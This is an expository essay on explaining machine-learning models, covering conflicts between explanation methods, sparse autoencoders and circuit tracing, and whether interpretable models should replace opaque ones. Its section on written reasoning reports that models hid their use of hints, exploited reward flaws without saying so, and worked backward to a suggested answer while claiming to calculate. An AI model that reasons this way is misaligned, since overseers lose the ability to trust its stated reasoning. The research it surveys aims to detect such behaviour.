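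### When methods disagree about one model

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The study measured how often explanations disagree but left the reasons for future research.

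Sometimes the reason is that the methods answer different questions. Consider the score 2·x1²·x2, which gives the same points as the product model when each fact is 0 or 1. For an applicant with both facts, compared with one who has neither, four methods give these results:

| Method | Short history | High credit use | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | Rate of change at the applicant's exact position |
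| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | Average rate along a straight line from the baseline |
| SHAP | 1 | 1 | Average contribution over both orders of adding the facts |
| Removing one fact | 2 | 2 | Fall in the score after one correction |

Every number is correct. The methods measure different things, as the mean and the median do, so no single method is the right one. This is a good but limited defence of post-hoc methods. It also gives whoever supplies the explanation a duty to state what the numbers measure, because an applicant who receives only "4/3 and 2/3" cannot tell.

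But not all disagreement is harmless in this way. LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs, and it is hard to think of a useful question that a method answers by ranking the first comma in a random sequence as most important. Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the most biased. They cautiously suggest that an explanation far from the rest is more likely to be wrong. But this result is partly built into the comparison, because if most methods choose positions fairly evenly, a method that doesn't will automatically differ from most of them.

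Most methods can also agree on a wrong answer, as SHAP and integrated gradients do about the effect of a single correction in the product model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer choosing how much agreement to aim for. This could save developers some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, and the extra training goal may change the model. The paper presents explanations in general as one signal to use alongside other checks.

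### When accurate models get different explanations

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Suppose short credit histories and high credit use nearly always occur together. One lender refuses everyone with a short history, and another refuses everyone with high credit use. The lenders make almost the same decisions and are about equally accurate. An applicant with both traits gets a different explanation from each lender, and each explanation is faithful to that lender's model.

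*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how common this is. A hypothesis class is a family of models, such as linear models or models built from trees. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression three times on each of 24 datasets. It looked only at test cases where all five models gave the same yes/no answer, which were 68.3% of cases on average. It then ranked the inputs by their SHAP scores for each model and compared each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It made 93,510 of these comparisons.

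The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the regression. On 20 of the datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three inputs, although only 8.0% had none of the three in common.

These differences could change the outcome of an audit. On an income dataset, one of the tree-based models mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the regression mostly relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have a reason to investigate the regression but not the tree-based model, even for people who got the same prediction from both.

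Thackshanaramana attributes the gap mainly to interactions. In a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so the other inputs can't affect it. In a tree-based model, the score can also include a share of the input's interactions with other inputs. The paper offers a proof that the gap persists no matter how much data the models are trained on, and that it vanishes when the true relationship contains no interactions or when both classes of model can represent the same functions.

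The claim about relationships without interactions seems too strong. Suppose risk is high for the youngest and oldest applicants and low in between. Trees can fit that curve but a straight line can't, so the two models may score age quite differently even without an interaction. The two lenders above could also disagree without one, because a strong correlation between the facts is enough.

Nor does the family of the model explain everything. A controlled experiment compared models trained on identical data. A tree-based model and a regression had a correlation of 0.37, while two copies of the tree-based model trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result, but a perfect 1 suggests that changing the seed had no effect on the model at all. A further experiment also included neural networks:

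| Pair of models | Share of pairs with correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree-based model did. Thackshanaramana suspects that training leads networks to different solutions that make similar predictions, and admits that the paper's theory doesn't cover this.

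The paper proposes a reliability score for each case. An analyst takes several models that make the same prediction and averages the rank correlations between all pairs of their explanations. An explanation counts as stable above 0.7 and tentative between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, the paper advises against presenting any single model's explanation as definitive. A check computed the score from four models and compared the result with a fifth. The chance of agreement was 89.2% for cases above 0.7 and 34.1% for cases below 0.5.

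Those figures come from the same datasets that supplied the thresholds, so the score may do worse on others. The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. If four tree-based models had correlations of 0.9 with one another and only 0.4 with the regression, the average would still be 0.7, because six of the ten pairs contain only trees. The results may not fully apply to other explanation methods. The gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.08 with LIME on five of the datasets, compared with 0.26 with SHAP in the main study.

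Thackshanaramana rejects the possible defence that different models' explanations offer complementary views of the same data, arguing that complementary views would differ in a regular way, whereas the models agree closely on some cases and hardly at all on others. This argument seems to conflict with the paper's main finding, which is that disagreement follows a regular pattern by family of model. Thackshanaramana accepts that someone choosing between models for a particular dataset might find the disagreement informative.

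Whether the reliability score matters depends on what the explanation is for. A refused applicant needs to know why this lender's model refused them, and a faithful explanation of that model is correct even if the reasons would differ in four other models. A scientist who wants to learn from the data has more reason to worry about a low score, because at most one of several conflicting explanations can be right about the world.

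### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to know how a phenomenon such as a disease works, meaning its causes and mechanisms. A high reliability score wouldn't answer that question, and Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that no amount of accuracy and faithfulness could. In their account, the model approximates the phenomenon and the explanation approximates the model. Scientists check the model by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and they check the explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither check uses information about the phenomenon's causes and mechanisms.

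Oh and Jin make the argument with three cases, each harder to detect than the last. In a 2021 study, Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the image's left or right side. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the maps were faithful. But the markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish the markers from diseased lung tissue, and people could do so only because they knew about X-rays and where the images came from.

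Testing at other hospitals exposed that mistake, but it can't expose a false cue that holds everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that relies on position and one that relies on signs of disease would then make identical predictions for every patient anyone can collect data on. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but to get one, researchers would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Either step requires knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the model and its explanation don't provide.

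In the last case there is no false cue, and the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. It may still produce its outputs by a different process, as the one-neuron network does when it returns the product model's four scores without multiplying the two facts. If some natural process worked by multiplication, both models would predict it perfectly, but only a faithful account of the product model's calculations would describe the process correctly. A scientist who happened to have the product model would be right about the process only by luck, because the network would have passed the same checks.

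Scientists can build known causes into the model from the start, so that a faithful explanation has to describe the real structure. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the structure then comes from the scientists' assumption and not from the model's accuracy. The assumption may also specify which parts influence which others without specifying how the model carries out each step.

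The argument is strongest for mechanisms. What Oh and Jin call structure includes counterfactual relations, meaning what would happen if something changed, and for these the last case is less clear. Suppose engineers know that a model correctly predicts the damage to a bridge for every combination of wind and ice, including combinations they set up themselves. They then know that wind does harm only when there is ice, even if they don't know how the damage occurs. Oh and Jin could fairly answer that the engineers learned this from experiments on the bridge, which are evidence from outside the chain.

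They therefore reject claims about how a phenomenon actually works when the only support is an accurate model and a faithful explanation, but they allow a weaker claim about how it might work. Even the weaker claim needs outside support. The suggested structure should fit existing theory, match evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be testable on the phenomenon itself. On this view, a biologist who finds that an accurate model relies on an interaction between two genes has a hypothesis worth testing in the laboratory, provided an experiment could show it to be wrong.

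## Explaining large neural networks from the inside

Methods such as SHAP and LIME relate a network's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the network's internal activity and try to break the computation into steps that people can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and describes its aims as a richer understanding of networks and more reliable control over them. If every step had a clear meaning, a large network would be decomposable, like a small decision tree.

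Researchers look for a network's internal steps after it has been trained, usually by training a second model on its activity. Oh and Jin note that some people distinguish this work from post-hoc explanation. They also point out that an account of a network's internal steps, like a SHAP score, comes from applying a procedure to a finished model. In that sense it is clearly post-hoc. It is less clear whether the procedure finds parts the network already had or only a convenient way to describe it.

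### Why single neurons make poor parts

Neurons are the obvious parts to divide a network into, because the network computes each neuron's value and passes it on. In a tiny network, a neuron may also have a clear meaning. For example, the one neuron in the network that reproduces the product model is active only when both facts hold. But a typical neuron in a large language model is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated things.

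When a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, researchers usually explain it by superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. Suppose a network has two neurons, and a legal text gives them the values (1, 0), a French text (0, 1), and a recipe (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both law and cooking, so an analyst who labelled it "law" would be wrong about every recipe. The network represents cooking as a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across both neurons.

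### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the list of activity values x at one place in a language model and rebuilds it as

x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm.

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder learns once and uses for every text. Each z is zero or positive and measures how strongly that direction is present in the current text. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

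‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets how heavily. Some newer versions instead limit the number of active features directly. There are usually far more features than values in x. The main experiments by Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features to describe 2,304 values, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

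An autoencoder that has learned all three directions in the example can rebuild the recipe's (0.6, 0.8) perfectly in two ways. It can use law at 0.6 and French at 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or cooking at 1, for a penalty of λ. The lower penalty selects cooking, which is correct. But a French legal text with those strengths would produce the same activity, so the autoencoder would encode it as cooking too. The objective favours explanations that use few features and does not test whether the rest of the network uses the same directions.

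Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, for example.

### Replacing part of the network

An autoencoder describes the activity at one place in a network, but not how that activity produces the activity at the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed this with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input to part of a network and predicts that part's output, so it can replace that part.

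The language models in this study have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and MLP layers process the information at each token. The researchers built a replacement model by replacing only the MLP layers with sparsely active features, many of which people can label. Each feature takes its input from the network's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

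To explain what the original model does with one prompt, they take these steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity.
2. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their recorded values. They also fix the scaling factors that keep the activity within a steady range.
3. At each token and layer, they add an error node, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
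4. They draw a graph that links tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. The strength of each link is the activity of the source multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target.
5. They remove the nodes and links with the least influence on the output, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

Because of the second step, the influences on a feature add up, and the feature becomes active when their total passes a threshold. This makes the graph readable but also local to one prompt, since another prompt would produce different attention patterns and error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function closely near one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

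A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), used a replacement model with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step one.

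### How much of the behaviour the graphs capture

Without error nodes, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts by keeping only those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used its own set of prompts, so the two results don't show how much replacement models have improved.

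Error nodes make the outputs always match, so researchers measure how much of the graph depends on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than errors. One example graph by Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a newer design averaged 0.62 and 0.90 over 100 prompts, while two alternative designs both averaged 0.58 and 0.89. So even in recent work, more than a third of the influence passes through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret.

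Making a graph small enough to read loses more. For one prompt about an acronym, the standard setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55, and its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier work on Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 features explained most of its behaviour on a grammar task, whereas explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits that researchers interpreted were smaller still and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

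Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved even in those examples.

Some of the failures follow from the method. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". A model can complete the name by attending to the earlier "Sally", because it also followed "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to it, because the researchers had fixed the attention patterns. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

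In another case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The standard graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it answers a question about a familiar person, an analyst has to know that those features would otherwise have been active.

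### Changing features and watching the output

The best evidence for the recovered features comes from interventions on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. One would expect these changes if the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

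They also studied how Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

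Such experiments are necessary because a replacement can match a model's outputs but compute them differently, as the one-neuron network does with the product model. If an analyst sets x1 to 0 and x2 to 2, the product model still returns 0, but the network returns 2. Ameisen and colleagues ran comparable tests by changing activity in the original model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction of change. The differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

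These results support using the graphs as a source of hypotheses, but the published interventions are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked only the direction of the effect. They also tried several layers and reported the one where the effect was largest. The procedure holds some earlier activity at values that are bound to agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output.

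The replacement model can also leave out steps. On a prompt that paired capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This is easier to read, but it hides any later stage where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the original model.

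### Different features from the same network

If autoencoders recovered a network's real parts, two training runs on the same activity should find mostly the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). For one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, runs that started from different random numbers shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

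Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each example combined about 20 of them. When all the directions were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none but still reproduced about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as the researchers expect in real networks, the best type recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%. They missed the rare directions. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activity quite well from the wrong features.

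Nobody knows the right features for a real model's activity, so the researchers used a random control. They trained ordinary autoencoders on activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
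| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To score the labels, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts activated it. In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

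The control is only partly random, because its directions still had plenty of room to learn. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a direction that started at right angles to a useful one could turn until their similarity was 0.6. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance reproduced fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Only performance at recognising a concept from one feature stayed about as good as with ordinary training, probably because some of tens of thousands of random features will match a concept by chance.

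Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. This reading is reasonable because trained features could be real even if near-random directions score just as well. The study didn't test transcoders, so its results may not apply to circuit tracing.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests could single out one explanation even in a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second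 is 1, and output 1 in either case.

The researchers ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, as if it were a complete network, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways. These explanations passed a causal test, because changing the neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step.

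Some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the count may overstate their variety. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still didn't leave a single explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, which suggests that a network with less spare capacity may allow fewer explanations. A language model has to learn many tasks, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check whether this reduces the number of explanations.

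One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if people can use it to predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over this point. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may change a network's output through a normally dormant pathway, and so misrepresent how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation in question still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both can be right, because prediction and control are enough for an engineer who wants to steer a model's answers, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the model took without interference.

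### Training networks with few connections

Another response is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance, replacing each removed part's activity with its average value.

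The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. In the quotation task, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention step then carried the type of mark to the end of the text. Removing just this circuit left the network unable to do the task.

These neurons and weights belong to the network itself, so nobody has to trust a replacement model. Barez and colleagues therefore classify weight-sparse training as interpretability by design. But the labels still come from people who study the neurons after training, and a neuron may respond to more than its label suggests. A sparse network also takes much more compute to train than an equally capable ordinary one. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny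 for a language model. They report early attempts to link sparse networks to existing ordinary ones, but such a link would again need evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2026, Madsen and colleagues argued that standard training does not require this written reasoning to reflect the model's internal computation. A model can therefore give a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way, and readers may mistake that argument for an account of how the model reached its answer.

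In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left it out 75% of the time and DeepSeek R1 61%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks that earned them points for wrong answers. They used these exploits on nearly every prompt, but in most of the tasks they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

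Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. The models could also easily use the hints without writing out any steps. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to write down intermediate steps to succeed, which makes it harder to leave out what matters. Even then, a model could omit its reason for choosing those steps.

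Circuit tracing allows a more direct check. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it they had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on the suggested 4, so the model had worked backwards from the suggestion while presenting its steps as a calculation.

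A model's explanation of an answer it has already given can also be wrong. Haiku added 36 and 59 using some features that estimated the sum and others that found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Unlike a SHAP score, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because the model generates the answer with the reasoning as input. Researchers can test this by inserting a mistake into the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023, the effect varied widely between tasks. A changed answer shows that the model used the reasoning, but the reasoning may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

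### Parts of the model or descriptions of it

Madsen and colleagues require the variables in an explanation to be native, meaning that the model itself computes with them on the way to its output. A neuron in a weight-sparse network meets this condition, but an autoencoder or transcoder feature doesn't automatically meet it, because the original network never runs the second model that calculates the feature's strength. An analyst can measure the network's activity along the feature's direction, but could do the same for a random direction. There is a stronger case for treating the feature as part of the network if later layers respond specifically to its direction.

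Researchers could test whether each feature is a part the network uses by predicting, before they intervene, how much changing it by a given amount will alter specific outputs. They would make the change in the original network on new prompts, then repeat the experiment with random directions and with features from other training runs. If one set of features predicted the results much better than the others, that would be good evidence that the network uses those features. If several incompatible sets did equally well, they would all be descriptions of the network rather than parts it uses, and researchers would choose among them for convenience.

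The Texas features pass a rough version of this test, because replacing them with California features produced the capital the graph implied. There is much less evidence of this kind for individual features, especially for their effects many layers later. For now, it is safer to treat most recovered features as descriptions, some of which identify a real intermediate step. An engineer can use a graph to find a possible cause of an answer and then test it on the original model. But a suspected cause that is missing from the graph may still affect the answer through the error nodes, the attention patterns or features that the second model never learned.

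## Whether to explain complex models or replace them

Post-hoc methods take a complex model as given and try to describe it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should instead use a readable model from the start when a decision matters a great deal to someone, as in parole or medical treatment. Her argument has three premises:

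- A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere.
- Such errors are unacceptable in serious decisions about people.
- A readable model that is about as accurate usually exists.

The third premise matters most. If it holds for a lender's data, the lender loses almost nothing by replacing its complex model, however good post-hoc explanations are. If it fails, the lender has to weigh worse predictions against worse explanations, and then the first two premises matter a great deal.

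### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be equivalent to the model, so people could use it and discard the original. If they still need the original, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with a model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and someone who receives one explanation usually can't tell whether it is wrong for their case. Even a surrogate that matched every output could misdescribe the model, because it might compute those outputs from different inputs.

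Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica journalists fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because the regression may have modeled age incorrectly.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a score depends only on age, giving 3 points to people aged 20 and 1 point to people aged 24. An analyst compares two racial groups but records everyone's age only as under 25. In the first group, 80% are 20 and the rest are 24, so the average score is 2.6. In the second, the proportions are reversed and the average is 1.4. The analyst's surrogate will attribute the 1.2-point difference to race, which the score ignores. The first group's higher scores may still be unfair, but removing race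 from the model would not change them.

The premise is convincing for surrogates but does not hold for all post-hoc explanations, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For an applicant with both a short history and high credit use, the statement "correcting the short history would lower your score by two points" is exactly true of the product model, but it could not replace the model. A logic-based explanation is also true but incomplete.

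In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that surrogates can give people real understanding even though they are false in places. Scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, yet a student who learns it understands something about gases. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the advantage of returning favours.

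Fleisher names three benefits of such idealisations and finds all of them in LIME:

- They make a model simple enough to follow, as a linear surrogate does.
- They flag what makes no important difference. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out parts of an image.
- They hide some real influences so that people can concentrate on others. LIME ignores large changes to a case, because an applicant can more easily make small ones.

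The third benefit fits the credit example well. LIME's weights for the product model, fitted in a very narrow neighbourhood, are a useful idealisation if the applicant knows that they cover only one correction.

The second benefit is less certain. Physicists know from experiments when they can ignore the forces between molecules, but a zero coefficient from LIME may result only from the kernel width the analyst chose, as Garreau and von Luxburg found.

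Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare surrogates to scientific models but draw a more cautious conclusion. Engineers can rely on Newton's physics because they know it fails at very high precision and at very large or small scales. A surrogate is similarly useful to an expert who knows where it fails, but it can mislead a layperson who doesn't. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those known to match the phenomenon, those known not to match it, and those nobody has checked. Developers seldom tell people who receive an explanation which of its properties belong in which group.

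Fleisher answers such doubts by arguing that people should judge surrogates by the same standards as scientific models, such as successful prediction. He concedes that many current explanations may not meet those standards, because methods often disagree and some are easy to manipulate. His argument defeats the claim that a false explanation can never give understanding, but an analyst still has to show that a particular explanation does.

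### Whether decisions about people can tolerate the errors

An engineer can learn from a rough explanation and correct it later, but someone refused a loan may get only one letter. Fleisher himself sets a stricter standard here. If a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low when the decision depended on something else, it has failed to give the justification it owed.

The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen develop this concern in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They think an explanation should help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and support moral and legal judgements such as blame. In their view, current post-hoc methods often do none of these, because they generate a rationale separately from the decision. Laws that require such explanations could therefore make decisions seem transparent when they are not. They accept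 that a readable model will sometimes be less accurate, and want policymakers to address that trade-off openly.

The objection to post-hoc explanation is strongest when an applicant wants the actual reasons for a decision. If a surrogate reproduces the model's decision from inputs the model didn't use, an applicant who contests those inputs isn't challenging the basis for the decision. The objection is weaker when the applicant wants to plan what to change, since a lender can change one entry in the applicant's record, run the model again and report the new decision. This gives a correct post-hoc answer even if nobody understands the model.

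The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requires a company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The case arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

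Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The judgment gives some support to each side. An inaccurate post-hoc explanation would not describe the procedure the company actually applied. But even a lender with a perfectly readable model can't just send the applicant its formula. SHAP scores alone would not tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result, but rerunning the model with that data would.

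Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect them and rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. It applies even if a person makes the final decision.

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so it is less clear whether people have to wait until those dates to use it.

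### Whether testing protects people better

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for explanations in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, such as having good grounds to trust its outputs or preventing discrimination. She argues that they can often achieve these purposes directly. An auditor can measure how often the model is right on new cases, compare its decisions across groups, and look for bias in the training data. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar point about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective.

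A large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a readable model. Suppose a complex model makes 300 wrong decisions about 10,000 applicants and a readable one makes 500. If all errors are equally serious, the readable model protects applicants better only if people find and correct over 200 more errors with it than they would with the complex model.

Seeing how a model works doesn't guarantee that people will correct its mistakes, so researchers have to measure whether they do. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't.

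Testing can also miss problems, as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk shows. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the data about a particular person are correct. Rudin describes a parole board that turned down a prisoner with a nearly perfect record because his COMPAS score had been miscalculated. In principle, he could have found the error without an explanation of the model by checking the data entered about him. But COMPAS can use more than 130 items, so an explanation could have helped him decide which to check first.

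Krishnan's argument therefore applies best to protecting groups, while an explanation is most useful to an individual whose case is unusual or whose record is wrong. A lender can protect groups and also give individuals explanations, as long as it doesn't have to give up much accuracy.

### Whether an equally accurate readable model exists

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her argument starts from what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy comes close to the best available. It has three steps:

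1. Any set of records is finite, so many different models usually fit it about equally well.
2. If these models are varied enough, some of them are probably close to a simple function.
3. That simple function is then about as accurate as the others, so it belongs to the set too.

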